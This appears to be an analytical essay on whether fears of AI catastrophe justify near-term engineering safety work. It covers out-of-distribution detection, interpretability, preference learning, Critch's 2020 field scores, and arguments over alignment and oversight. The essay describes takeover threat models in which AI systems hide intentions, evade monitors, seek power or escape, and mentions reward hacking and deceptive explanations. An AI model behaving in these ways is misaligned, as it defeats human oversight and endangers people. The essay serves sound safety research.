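# Does the case for long-run catastrophic AI risk support near-term engineering safety work?

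## The two reasons for safety work and the steps between them

On the broadest definition, AI safety research is any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. People commonly give two reasons for doing it. One is the harm that present systems cause or could soon cause. The other is the fear that far more capable systems will kill or permanently disempower humanity. Many people fund or do work on present systems because of that fear, and both reasons often apply to the same piece of work.

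Out-of-distribution detection, for example, is a family of methods for noticing when an input is unlike the examples a machine-learning model learned from, so that the system can stop, call a person or fall back on a cautious routine. These methods, which overlap with anomaly detection, are useful because a model's accuracy on familiar kinds of input is a poor guide to its accuracy on others. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews them for self-driving cars, robots and other machines that can injure people. One of its examples is a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car's makers planned for. A European sign may be so rare that hardly any training photographs show it, and the model may have failed to learn another sign that the photographs do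 show. The overall distribution of inputs, p(x), can also change, as when a camera system trained on daytime pictures is used at night, even though the correct label for any given picture, described by p(y|x), stays the same.

The near-term reason for this work needs little argument. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that chest X-rays can accidentally end up in software that reads photographs of the back of the eye, and that a filter can catch them before the software attempts a diagnosis. In a factory or on a road, a vision system can miss a worker or a pedestrian and give no warning. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built a monitor to catch such failures. Among the images the monitor let through, the vision system found 84.5% of the people, compared with 64.3% without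 the monitor, at a false-positive rate of 5%. They also note that an image being unfamiliar is different from the detector failing on it, so even in these near-term uses, older methods that look for unfamiliar images detect the danger only indirectly.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) give the long-run reason for safety work in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They hope that anomaly detection will one day provide an "AI watchdog" that spots rogue AI systems with plenty of lead time. They also filled in a risk questionnaire for their earlier paper on Outlier Exposure, a technique that trains a detector on varied unusual inputs, which makes it better at detecting kinds it has never seen. In their answer about what is at stake, they imagine weapons that are themselves misaligned, power-seeking AIs. They write that anomaly detection might be essential for finding such weapons because someone or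 something would probably be hiding them.

A filter for stray X-rays and a monitor for hidden, hostile AI share a name and some mathematics, but that doesn't settle whether fear of hostile AI is a good reason to build the filter.

### What the terms cover

Near-term engineering safety is technical work that makes current and soon-to-be-released AI systems more reliable and less harmful. It includes making models robust, testing and monitoring them, and training them to follow instructions. The near-term reason for this work is to reduce the harm that these systems do or could soon do.

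Much of this work borrows from safety engineering, an older discipline that deals with all kinds of engineered systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes three of its activities. Hazard identification looks for cases in which using a system leads to an unwanted outcome, such as a car misreading a half-hidden stop sign. Risk analysis estimates how likely each hazard is. Risk management proposes ways to reduce the total risk, such as a detector that slows the car when the sign looks strange. The paper counts anomaly detection among the methods that use this approach, but much of the theoretical writing about AI catastrophe does not use it.

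In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) bases the long-run case on two claims. The first is that engineers can, in the not-too-distant future, build a machine that far exceeds humans in the abilities that matter for taking over the world. The second is that, unless they make sure its goals fit human values, the machine may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare. Two theses support the second claim. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a more intelligent machine need not be kinder. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that nearly any final goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself, gather resources and hide its intentions while it is still weak. Häggström grants that nobody has proved the second claim, but thinks the support for it is too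 strong to ignore.

The feared catastrophe could leave humanity alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a world in which people remain numerous, even prosperous, but have lost their influence over the direction of civilization and have no realistic way to regain it. Handing tasks to machines does not by itself meet this description, because the loss of influence has to be permanent.

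Technical alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that try to do what their designers or users want. This is a narrower aim than safety, because an aligned system can help a user do harm, and it can also make mistakes, as when a car that tries to stop at every stop sign fails to see one. Alignment concerns which goals a system has, whereas oversight means detecting and stopping systems that pursue harmful goals. An anomaly detector, for example, is an oversight tool and does not improve a system's goals.

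### Time, severity, certainty and capability

The labels "near-term" and "long-run" cover more than a difference in date. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) identify four separate questions behind them: how advanced the AI systems are, how far in the future their effects fall, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Writers tend to group the answers together, so that a "near-term" issue is one that arises now, from existing systems, with mostly immediate consequences, while a "long-term" issue arises far in the future, from much more advanced systems, and is severe and lasting.

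Even people who want to bring the two camps together slip into separating near-term from long-term concerns by certainty as well as by date. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) call the divide a mistake, but the abstract contrasts immediate challenges, such as privacy and algorithmic bias, with longer-term concerns "that are less certain".

These features don't always occur together. Existing systems can have lasting effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone, for example, ask whether injustices from current algorithms could make inequality irreversibly worse. Likelihood and severity also vary separately. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) use a chart from corporate risk management with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. They tentatively put runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact,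 and discrimination by data-driven systems at very high likelihood and lower impact. Someone who thinks runaway AI is likely would raise its likelihood on the chart without changing its impact.

Treating these questions as one has led people to argue about different things. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about how important and how tractable the problem is today.

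A catastrophe could also come soon. Häggström recalls that the most respected forecast of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, and that by 2024 many estimates had fallen to less than ten years. He therefore proposes dropping the phrase "long-term". In the long-run case, "long-run" refers to how long the loss would last, not when it would begin. Short timelines can both help and hinder safety work. If the dangerous systems arrive in a few years, they may closely resemble the ones researchers can study now, but there is also less time for a method to mature or for anyone to find out that it fails.

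Severity changes how much safety is enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines": a system that succeeds with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% gives one nine and 99.99% gives four. For many products, people can accept the risk that remains after a certain number of nines. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that an existential catastrophe has no such level, because even one would be too many, and each extra nine cuts the chance of it tenfold. Someone who accepts the long-run case might therefore keep improving a detector long after a car maker would have stopped. This adds to the near-term rationale, provided the detector is relevant to the catastrophe.

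### The inference in five premises

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* says in its abstract that research directions, policies and collaborations that people develop now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. That seems right, but it doesn't show that they would make catastrophe less likely. Sætra and Danaher offer the analogy of a chemical company that has to worry about spills and also about a long-term threat to its whole operating model. They argue that competent managers deal with both. But the two problems need different measures, since managers have to control the spills and also prepare to change the operating model. A manager who proposed a better valve as the answer to the long-term threat would need to explain how it helped.

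Spelled out, the explanation that near-term safety work needs has five premises:

1. The risk that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity is large.
2. Technical alignment is the route that can reduce this risk.
3. Work on present systems transfers to the more capable systems that would cause the catastrophe.
4. The side effects of the work do not cancel the gain.
5. The work would not happen anyway.

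If all five hold, the long-run case supports near-term engineering safety work.

Each premise is a matter of degree, and a rough formula shows how they combine. Let r be the probability of the catastrophe, g the share of that risk that the work would remove if it carried over completely, t the share of this benefit that does carry over, s the risk that side effects add, and c the chance that nobody else would have done the work. The work then lowers the probability of catastrophe by

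c × (r × g × t − s).

Suppose, for illustration, that r is 10%, g is 1%, t is 20%, s is 0.01 percentage points and c is 25%. The work then lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 40,000. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 200,000 lives saved, so it is easy to see why the argument attracts people even after heavy discounting. But if s is 0.03 percentage points, the work raises the risk by the same amount.

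High stakes don't make every contribution to safety worth making, because they multiply the harm from side effects just as they multiply the benefit. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that the ability to cope with a loss of control may be zero, and they conclude that the risk is in a sense limitlessly great. Stakes that high make it more important to know whether the bracket in the formula is positive, but they don't change its sign.

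The long-run case for building the anomaly detector depends on thinking the risk of catastrophe is more than negligible, but even someone who thinks the risk is enormous still has to establish four more steps. The premise about technical alignment doesn't cover the detector, which belongs to oversight. A defender can widen the premise to include oversight, but must then argue that oversight can reduce the risk. Work on single systems also may not address every version of the danger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose control bit by bit as machines replace them in the economy, the state and culture, and that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to stop this.

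A separate question is whether safety methods developed for current systems would transfer to a hostile AI. A chest X-ray mixed in with eye photographs is not disguised, whereas a hostile AI would have every reason to look normal. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) warned in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that detection could become especially hard once malicious people use machine learning to evade it. Hodge and colleagues describe the safety case for an autonomous vehicle as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe under stated operating conditions. The guarantee does not hold outside those conditions, and a much more capable system that tries to deceive its monitors would be very far outside them.

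Side effects need checking even when a method works and transfers. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) examines twenty-nine research directions for their value to human survival and lists possible negative side effects for every one. For anomaly detection, one possible side effect is that the research makes models more capable in general. On a standard image-recognition test, Hendrycks and Mazeika found that more accurate models also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so a researcher can raise the safety score just by building a more capable model. They add that detection can be improved without much gain in general capability. The side effect therefore needs to be measured case by case.

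The last premise creates a difficulty for anyone who cites both reasons at once. Hospitals and car makers have their own motives to pay for detectors. The stronger the near-term reason, the more likely someone will do the work without considering extinction, and the less a funder worried about extinction adds by paying for it.

Hendrycks and Mazeika would object to part of this procedure. They argue that accidents in complex systems rarely have a single root cause, and that requiring each project to show a direct link to a failure wrongly excludes work with diffuse benefits. Research on present systems can improve safety culture, make safety features cheaper and produce tested ideas for use in a crisis. They also cite an estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development, which favours starting now.

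The objection is fair against anyone who insists that a detector must itself catch the rogue AI. It widens what can count as transfer, since habits, benchmarks and trained people may carry over where a method does not, but something must still carry over. The 75% figure concerns decisions early in the development of a given system. Today's image classifier is an early stage of tomorrow's autonomous agent only if there is enough continuity between them, and that continuity is in question. Diffuse benefits can also come with diffuse side effects, and other people may supply the benefits anyway.

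Rejecting the inference does not refute the long-run case, since a person can think the risk of catastrophe is high and still conclude that the money should go to other work. It also does not weaken the near-term rationale, which uses none of the five premises. An eye clinic that sometimes feeds chest X-rays into its software needs a filter whether or not superintelligence ever arrives, and the clinic can judge the filter by how many X-rays it stops.

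## Different catastrophes make different near-term work relevant

Which near-term work is relevant depends on which catastrophe someone fears, and people who agree that the risk of an AI catastrophe is large may have very different events in mind. Some fear an AI system that seizes control, others a group that uses AI to make a plague, and others decades of smaller harms that gradually cause society to collapse. A detector for hidden, hostile AI would help against a takeover but would do little about a plague or a gradual collapse.

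### Takeover by misaligned AI

An AI system could take control of the world without being better than people at everything. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, defines a weaker condition called prepotence. An AI system is prepotent if its release would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be unstoppable in this way, but Critch and Krueger think a narrower ability could be enough. A system might do science and engineering better than all human experts together, copy itself and use up resources faster than people could respond, or persuade nations to hand over control. They point out that a virus can kill a much more intelligent animal because it only has to get past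 the immune system.

Critch and Krueger argue that such a system would be dangerous even if it didn't want power. People need oxygen, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures and air pressures, whereas machines can already work under the sea and on Mars. Most large changes to the planet would leave it unfit for people, and a prepotent system would make large changes that nobody could undo. This argument is persuasive for a system picked at random from all possible ones, but companies don't pick at random, since they build products for living customers. Critch and Krueger grant that coordinated care would lower the risk, though they say nobody has the theory needed to work out by how much.

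Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system misaligned only if humanity could not survive its release. A system that kept people alive but powerless would not count as misaligned, although the case for long-run catastrophic risk includes that outcome.

To see what near-term work might help, we can ask how someone might come to release such a system. Critch and Krueger sort the ways this could happen by what the developers knew and intended. Several teams might create the system together, with nobody responsible for the whole. A single team might not notice how powerful its system is, or might know its power but be wrong about its goals. Someone might steal the system, or it might get out by accident. The developers might also release it on purpose, knowing what it is.

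Failures to notice a system's power or goals give the clearest reason to work on present systems, because better tools for understanding AI would make such failures less likely. Interpretability research, for example, tries to show how a model arrives at its outputs, and Critch and Krueger hope it will let developers find dangerous abilities or goals before release. They also warn about a common shortcut in which a model, after making a decision, writes an explanation that may not match how it reached that decision. If developers reward explanations for being convincing, they train the model to deceive people whenever it has made a mistake.

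Calibrated confidence would help in a similar way. A system is well calibrated if about 90% of the statements it assigns a 90% probability are true. Doctors and investors could use such a system today, and a powerful system could shut down or act cautiously when it was unsure whether people would approve of its plan.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a piece of software has some property. Critch and Krueger argue for it because some tests are too dangerous to run, such as "will this system overthrow human society after it is deployed?" Engineers also calculate a bridge's loads rather than relying on tests alone. But a proof needs an exact statement of the property, and nobody knows how to write one for "does not overthrow society". The proofs Critch and Krueger cite deal with properties such as whether a small change to an input can alter a neural network's output.

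Learning from human feedback, part of a field that researchers in 2020 called preference learning, addresses a system's goals. It could help with near-term problems. Developers once trained a system to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, and it drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A system that learned what people wanted might have finished it. Critch and Krueger think such methods could also make developers less likely to release a powerful system with the wrong goals, but only if the methods still work on much more capable systems.

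These are four of their 29 research directions, which they chose because each could help humanity survive in some way. They do not rank the directions, and they expect researchers to pursue many of them for unrelated reasons. They use "safety" for risks of any size, including car crashes, and "existential safety" only for the risk of human extinction. They wrote in 2020 that the AI systems then in use posed no existential risk, but that solutions to those systems' safety problems might help later if the solutions generalised. They also argued that fairness and accountability, which people often don't regard as safety problems, could become relevant to existential safety, because bad governance of powerful enough AI could threaten human survival.

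### Misuse by people

Even a perfectly aligned AI system could help its user kill people, so someone who fears misuse has reason to work on keeping the wrong people from getting the system or its help.

ARCHES covers only part of this danger. Critch and Krueger consider hackers who steal an uncontrollable AI system, armies or terrorists who take one by force, and developers who release one out of malice or indifference. They leave out people who use a controllable AI system to design other weapons.

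*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a scenario in which private laboratories with little expertise in biology or chemistry use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Kasirzadeh cites a 2022 study by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals that looked at whether AI tools for drug discovery could design compounds resembling the nerve agent VX. Someone would still have to make and spread such a compound, but she argues that machine learning combined with specialist knowledge can substantially lower the technical barriers.

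Several kinds of near-term work make this harder. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor how people use it. Adversarial robustness, a model's ability to keep working when someone chooses inputs to make it fail, matters because attackers look for wording that gets round a refusal. In one image-recognition experiment that Critch and Krueger describe, changing a single pixel was enough to fool the classifier on 68% of the images. Security matters too, because anyone who steals a model's files can retrain it to drop the refusals.

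This work has an advantage over work on takeover because the attackers already exist. Fraudsters and hackers attack AI systems every day, and a would-be terrorist would use some of the same tricks. If a defence holds up against thousands of motivated people, that is relevant evidence that it works, even if future attackers will have better tools.

It also has two limits. Safeguards on one company's model don't stop someone who can download another model without them, and most misuse, however terrible, would not kill or permanently disempower humanity. The near-term rationale already gives a very good reason to prevent an attack that would kill a million people. The long-run case adds to that reason only for attacks that could end civilisation or leave their perpetrators in permanent control.

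### Accumulation of smaller harms

Kasirzadeh calls the familiar takeover scenario decisive because a single abrupt event, caused by an extremely capable AI system, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her main subject is accumulative risk, the possibility that many smaller harms from AI weaken society over time until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

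She compares the two as chains of cause and effect. In the decisive case, the disruption starts with one superintelligence and spreads quickly to finance, energy, manufacturing and communications, because all of them connect to it. Each gain makes the next one easier. For example, more computing power lets the system make better plans for getting still more. Nothing limits its growth the way a shortage of prey limits the number of predators.

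In the accumulative case, catastrophe results from many AI systems, none of which could cause it alone. Each disrupts some part of the economy, politics or military affairs, and the effects spread along particular connections, as when one trading error sets off a series of automated trades. Disruptions from different systems then make each other worse. Society may partly recover along the way, but it becomes less able to correct itself, until it collapses after a shock it would once have absorbed. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

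Her main example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and fake recordings and messages have made it hard to know what is true. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Financial markets crash and people riot. Because so few people trust one another or the authorities, nobody can organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

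If this is how the catastrophe would happen, much of the work on present harms is relevant to it. Protecting a power company from hackers and making fake recordings easier to detect each remove one of the causes. In the formula c × (r × g × t − s), t, the share of the benefit that carries over, would be close to 1 for this work, because systems much like today's would cause the damage. Research on privacy, discrimination and misinformation, which people worried about takeover have often treated as a separate subject, would also be relevant.

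The other terms now pose the difficulty. If thousands of harms contribute to the collapse, a typical project removes only a tiny share of the risk, so g is small. Some projects remove almost none. A chest X-ray among eye photographs can hurt a patient, but it doesn't bring a society closer to war, and Kasirzadeh herself says that not every social harm from AI has existential implications. The same repair is also worth much more when society is close to the threshold for collapse. She leaves that threshold for future research and proposes computer simulations to study how harms build up.

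Defenders of the accumulative view must also show that the collapse would be irreversible. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, and gives Covid-19 as an example. This supports the claim that a collapse could reach everywhere, which would be worse than past collapses because no untouched neighbour could help to rebuild, but it doesn't show that people would never rebuild. Covid-19 is an awkward example of irreversible harm, since most economies recovered within a few years.

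To close the gap, someone would have to explain what prevents recovery. The collapse might kill almost everyone, or it might lead to a government that nobody could remove because it uses AI to watch everyone. Critch and Krueger describe another possibility, in which companies run entirely by AI take over mining, manufacturing and trade until the economy no longer needs people as workers or customers. People would then have no bargaining power, and the machines' pollution or use of resources could make the Earth uninhabitable. It is easier to see why this outcome would be permanent, but it comes from machines replacing people, which is closer to *Gradual Disempowerment* than to Kasirzadeh's collapse. Protecting the power grid would do little to prevent it.

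Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of her view, in which the accumulated harms cause a catastrophe that need not be existential. That version is easier to believe and still gives a strong reason to reduce the harms, but it differs from the long-run case, which depends on the loss being permanent.

### Critch's scores in 2020

Later in 2020, Critch scored existing fields against each other, which he and Krueger had avoided doing. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) gives each of ten fields a score out of ten for how much contributions to it would help humanity survive. The scores account for possible harmful uses of the research. Critch called them entirely subjective and said he had made them with almost no deference to other researchers.

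Out-of-distribution robustness, which includes detecting unusual inputs, and preference learning are both central to near-term engineering safety, but they scored lowest, with 1 out of 10 each. Research on how several AI systems learn to act together scored 2, the theory of what agents are and how they decide scored 3, and methods for limiting an AI system's side effects scored 4. Human-robot interaction and fairness both scored 6. Computational social choice, which studies how algorithms can combine many people's wishes into a group decision, scored 7. Interpretability and accountability shared the top score of 8.

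His main objection to robustness research was that it would mostly help companies release AI products sooner, and he thought they already had strong reasons to pay for it. He also thought that robustness researchers seldom considered the society their work would affect. He expected companies to use preference learning to understand customers just well enough to sell them things. He argued that progress in technical alignment in general would also lead companies to release powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to agree on treaties. He still thought that people concerned about extinction could learn something from robustness and preference learning, and gave each 4 out of 10 for educational value.

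Critch's reasons for the high scores were mostly political. Interpretability would make developers less likely to misjudge their own systems, but he thought its most important use might be letting rival companies and countries inspect each other's AI, so they could cooperate more easily. Fairness research would get engineers used to thinking about society as a whole. It might also work against the concentration of power, and he thought it unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say. On accountability, he contrasted AI companies, which could build almost anything in a private laboratory, with drug companies, which need authorisation to develop viruses and have to accept outside audits.

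The low scores went mainly to research involving one AI system and at most one person, and the high scores mainly to research that takes account of many people. In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger had argued that a powerful system serving one user would not stay unique for long, because its makers would want to sell copies and competitors would want to imitate it. The copies could then interact in ways nobody had planned. Their example was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing automated trading systems contributed to a sudden plunge in the American stock market.

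A calculation by Critch shows how demanding this problem is. Suppose people hand a task to an AI system a million times, and any one of these occasions could lead to disaster. If each is independently safe with probability p, the chance that all are safe is p^1,000,000. To make that chance just 55%, p has to be about 99.99994%, which is more than six nines of reliability. The calculation is also a good argument for robustness research, and Critch acknowledged part of this when he said that knowing whether a task will remain safe as conditions change is an out-of-distribution problem.

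### Making later rules feasible

Critch thought that present technical research could help humanity survive mainly by making future regulation more feasible. He used the term "governance demand" for social or political pressure on AI developers to bring about or avoid some effect on society. Examples are "AI should be fair" and "AI should not cause human extinction." Lawmakers rarely require something that looks impossible, so a company can resist a demand by saying that the technology to meet it doesn't exist. This argument is weaker when the technology is one year away rather than ten, and much weaker when researchers have already published a method that works. Critch therefore wanted researchers to anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years and start developing solutions, without exaggerating how complete they were.

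Near-term work can reduce long-run risk in this way even if its methods are useless on much more powerful systems. A fairness test for today's software won't stop a takeover, but it could help establish that governments can set standards for AI and check that companies meet them. Later governments could then set standards for more dangerous systems.

It only works if the rules are good. Daniel Filan objected in the comments on Critch's post that many demands for accountability are unjust or ineffective. For example, established companies often get rules that mainly keep out competitors. Critch replied that starting to regulate a subject is valuable even when the first rules are imperfect, but he agreed that researchers should concentrate on legitimate demands.

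Rohin Shah made a stronger objection to the scores. Most governance demands require developers to give an AI system some loosely defined property, such as fairness or honesty. To do that, developers have to teach the system which behaviour has the property, which takes something very close to preference learning, and then make sure that it behaves that way in new situations, which takes robustness. If Shah is right, Critch's argument depends most on the fields he scored lowest.

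### Christiano's disagreement

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who co-wrote one of the preference-learning papers that Critch recommended, questioned the scores in the same discussion. He and Critch disagreed partly about how companies decide when to release a product. If a company releases a system as soon as its reliability R reaches a fixed level X, robustness research brings the release forward but doesn't make the released system more reliable. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, for example by releasing a system when R + V ≥ Y, where V is its speed and Y is some overall standard. If Y is 10, research that raises R from 6 to 7 lets the company release the system with a speed of 3 instead of 4, so the public gets a slower but more reliable product.

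Critch answered that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he thought treating it as the only factor was roughly correct. Neither of them offered data. The importance of reliability probably varies between products, since a regulator may set a fixed standard for a car's brakes, while a software company can release a chatbot that it knows makes mistakes. A score of 1 for the whole field therefore depends on an assumption that may hold for only part of it.

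Christiano also thought that Critch had missed the most direct reason to work on alignment. AI systems may try to do things that nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. Giving designers better control over what their systems try to do makes this less likely. Critch had described only two uses for alignment in preventing extinction. It could be a metaphor for making AI's overall effects compatible with human survival, or people could use alignment methods to govern powerful AI built to make the world safer, which Critch thought essentially meant trying to take over the world. Christiano pointed out that aligned AI could also help people negotiate agreements.

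Christiano suspected that he and Critch disagreed mostly because they had different estimates of how large the various risks are. Critch's reply supports this. He wrote that the largest share of his probability of catastrophe came from problems other than individual systems having different goals from their users or makers. Someone who puts most of the probability on that mismatch in goals could accept much of what Critch says about society and still give preference learning a high score.

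### From the 2020 scores to the present

The scores reflect the field as it was in 2020. Researchers then often tested preference learning on simulated robots and Atari games, and Critch saw advertising as its natural market. Since then, learning from human feedback has become a standard part of turning a language model into an assistant that follows instructions. Critch correctly predicted that the field would not be neglected, but its main use turned out to be much closer to alignment researchers' concerns than he expected. ARCHES's statement that existing systems posed no existential risk is also out of date as a description of the field, since it was about the AI of 2020, before companies sold general-purpose agents that write and run their own code.

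Regulation has also changed since Critch wrote that there were virtually no public rules about what AI companies could develop in private. The European Union's AI Act now sorts AI systems by risk and places duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. Kasirzadeh also describes a risk-management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and AI companies' own safety policies. These developments fit Critch's forecast that governance demands would grow, but they don't show that technical research made the rules possible.

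The table below gives a present-day judgement of seven kinds of work. The last column rates how directly each would reduce the risk, assuming it worked on the systems involved.

| Kind of work | Present harm it prevents | Catastrophe it bears on | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual-input detection | Medical software diagnoses the wrong kind of image | Takeover by an AI system that hides its behaviour | Weak, because a hostile system would try to look normal |
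| Adversarial robustness | Altered images fool a classifier, or users talk a chatbot out of its safeguards | Misuse, and takeover by a system that tries to fool its monitors | Strong for misuse, moderate for takeover |
| Interpretability | Developers fail to notice that a model relies on a misleading clue | Takeover by a system whose goals or abilities its developers misjudged | Strong |
| Learning from human feedback | An assistant ignores instructions or gives harmful advice | Takeover by a system with goals that nobody wanted | Disputed: direct for Christiano, 1 out of 10 for Critch |
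| Formal verification | A small change to an input causes a dangerous error | Takeover, and accumulation through failures of infrastructure | Weak for takeover, because nobody can state the property to prove; moderate for infrastructure |
| Fairness and accountability | People suffer biased decisions and cannot challenge them | Accumulation, and takeover by way of better regulation | Moderate for accumulation if the collapse would be irreversible; indirect for takeover |
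| Security | Criminals steal data or disrupt services | Misuse of stolen models, accumulation, and takeover by a system that escapes | Strong for misuse, moderate for the others |

Security work is somewhat relevant to all three catastrophes, so a funder who can't decide which is most likely has a reason to favour it. The case for most other work depends more on which catastrophe the funder considers most likely. The split between catastrophes also affects estimates of how much a safeguard reduces the total risk. Suppose someone puts the total risk of catastrophe at 10%, made up of 6 percentage points for takeover, 3 for accumulation and 1 for misuse. A safeguard that removes a hundredth of the misuse risk lowers the total by 0.01 percentage points. Multiplying that hundredth by the full 10% would overstate the safeguard's value tenfold.

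## The argument that technical alignment is the only viable route

People who fear a takeover by misaligned AI often work on technical alignment because they think nothing else could prevent it. They believe companies will keep building more capable systems, governments won't stop them, and nobody will be able to control a machine much smarter than humans. They conclude that safety depends on giving the machine the right goals. This reasoning supports the second premise of the inference, that technical alignment is the route that can reduce the risk.

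The reasoning works by elimination, so it needs a complete list of routes and good reasons for crossing off all but one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a list. The three philosophers start from a two-step argument for catastrophe: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either step is false, which could happen in four main ways:

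- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough.
- Ban: humanity forbids the research that would make AI powerful enough.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but destroying humanity would not serve its goals.
- Oversight: extremely powerful AI with dangerous goals exists, but people reliably detect and disable it.

The argument for alignment is that a plateau, a ban and oversight will all fail, so alignment is the only hope, and anyone who wants humanity to survive should work on it. Cappelen and colleagues give reasons for doubting the other three routes, but they don't draw this conclusion because they think the reasons for doubting alignment are just as serious.

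### The case against the other three

A technical plateau in AI would save humanity without anyone having to act. Some people expect one because they doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the danger doesn't require superintelligence, since millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities could threaten humanity if they ran much of the economy and many weapons. Critics also argue that larger language models won't learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human writing to train them on. These obstacles might delay powerful AI by decades, but Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years.

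Recent evidence also gives little support to a plateau in the near future. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. By May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's own model, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall. The company has an interest in that opinion, but the task lengths come from METR, an outside evaluator.

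A ban faces political obstacles. Many people don't believe that AI threatens humanity, and those who do may still want the profits. The more a society relies on AI, the harder it becomes to give up the next version. Developers are also racing one another, and the winner would collect the rewards while everyone shares the risk. Cappelen and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in 2024 that there was no emergency yet, only "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in".

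They see three ways a ban could still come about. People might reflect on the danger and choose a ban, AI systems might persuade them to, or accidents might frighten them into it. Accidents have stopped technologies before, as when the Hindenburg disaster ended the airship industry. But cars remain legal even though crashes kill more than a million people a year, and no ban that followed an accident has lasted close to a thousand years.

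Reflection may be even less promising. In a published reply, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh considers the precautionary principle, which is roughly that governments should avoid policies that carry a significant chance of very serious harm. A government that applies it to a single new model will probably approve the model, because one release adds very little risk and brings large benefits. If it applies the principle to all its AI decisions together, it may conclude that it should stop approving models. The principle doesn't specify which way to apply it, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to take the narrower view, as they have with climate change.

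Cappelen and colleagues argue against oversight on the grounds that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and that small chances of failure add up over time. They add that AI could help improve the safeguards, but new abilities would sometimes arrive before the protections against them, creating dangerous periods. Each system that turned out to be safe would also encourage developers to build a more powerful one.

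How much these objections matter depends on how long oversight has to last. If oversight had a one in a thousand chance of failing catastrophically each year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years, but a 99% chance of surviving ten. Someone who wants oversight to hold for a decade or two while researchers work on a lasting solution can accept most of what Cappelen and colleagues say and still think oversight is worth having.

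### The case against alignment

The alignment needed for human survival is less demanding than technical alignment. A powerful system that pursued only obscure mathematics and left people alone would be useless to its makers, but humanity would survive it. But Cappelen and colleagues give four reasons to doubt that powerful systems will be this harmless.

Companies want AI workers that pursue the company's success over long periods, often at the expense of rival firms, so developers will deliberately build systems that take sides in human conflicts. Whatever their other goals, these systems will need energy and computing hardware that people also want, and they may resist attempts to control them. An indifferent system would not end the danger, because its makers would go on to build one they could use. Existing alignment methods are weak. In one method, learning from human feedback, people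 compare pairs of answers and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this will work on much more powerful systems, and cite the AI company DeepMind's list of almost a hundred cases in which AI systems pursued the wrong thing.

They add that their objections to oversight also apply to alignment. If humanity needs every powerful system to have acceptable goals for thousands of years, small chances of getting one wrong accumulate. A person can't fairly rule out oversight because of this risk and ignore the same risk when judging alignment.

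In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc replies to all four objections. He argues that conflict doesn't necessarily lead to destruction. Countries pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and fight wars, but those facts alone don't show that countries will wipe out humanity. Anyone who thinks they will needs to explain how, for example by describing who controls the nuclear weapons and why those people would use them. Svarc thinks that Cappelen and colleagues need to give a similar explanation for AI.

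He also argues that even if instrumental convergence gives most systems a reason to seek some power, it doesn't determine how much they will seek or what they will give up to get it. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always seek more. To show that alignment will probably fail, Cappelen and colleagues would need the stronger claim, which they don't defend, that for a wide range of goals, a system's best plan is to seek power even if this destroys humanity.

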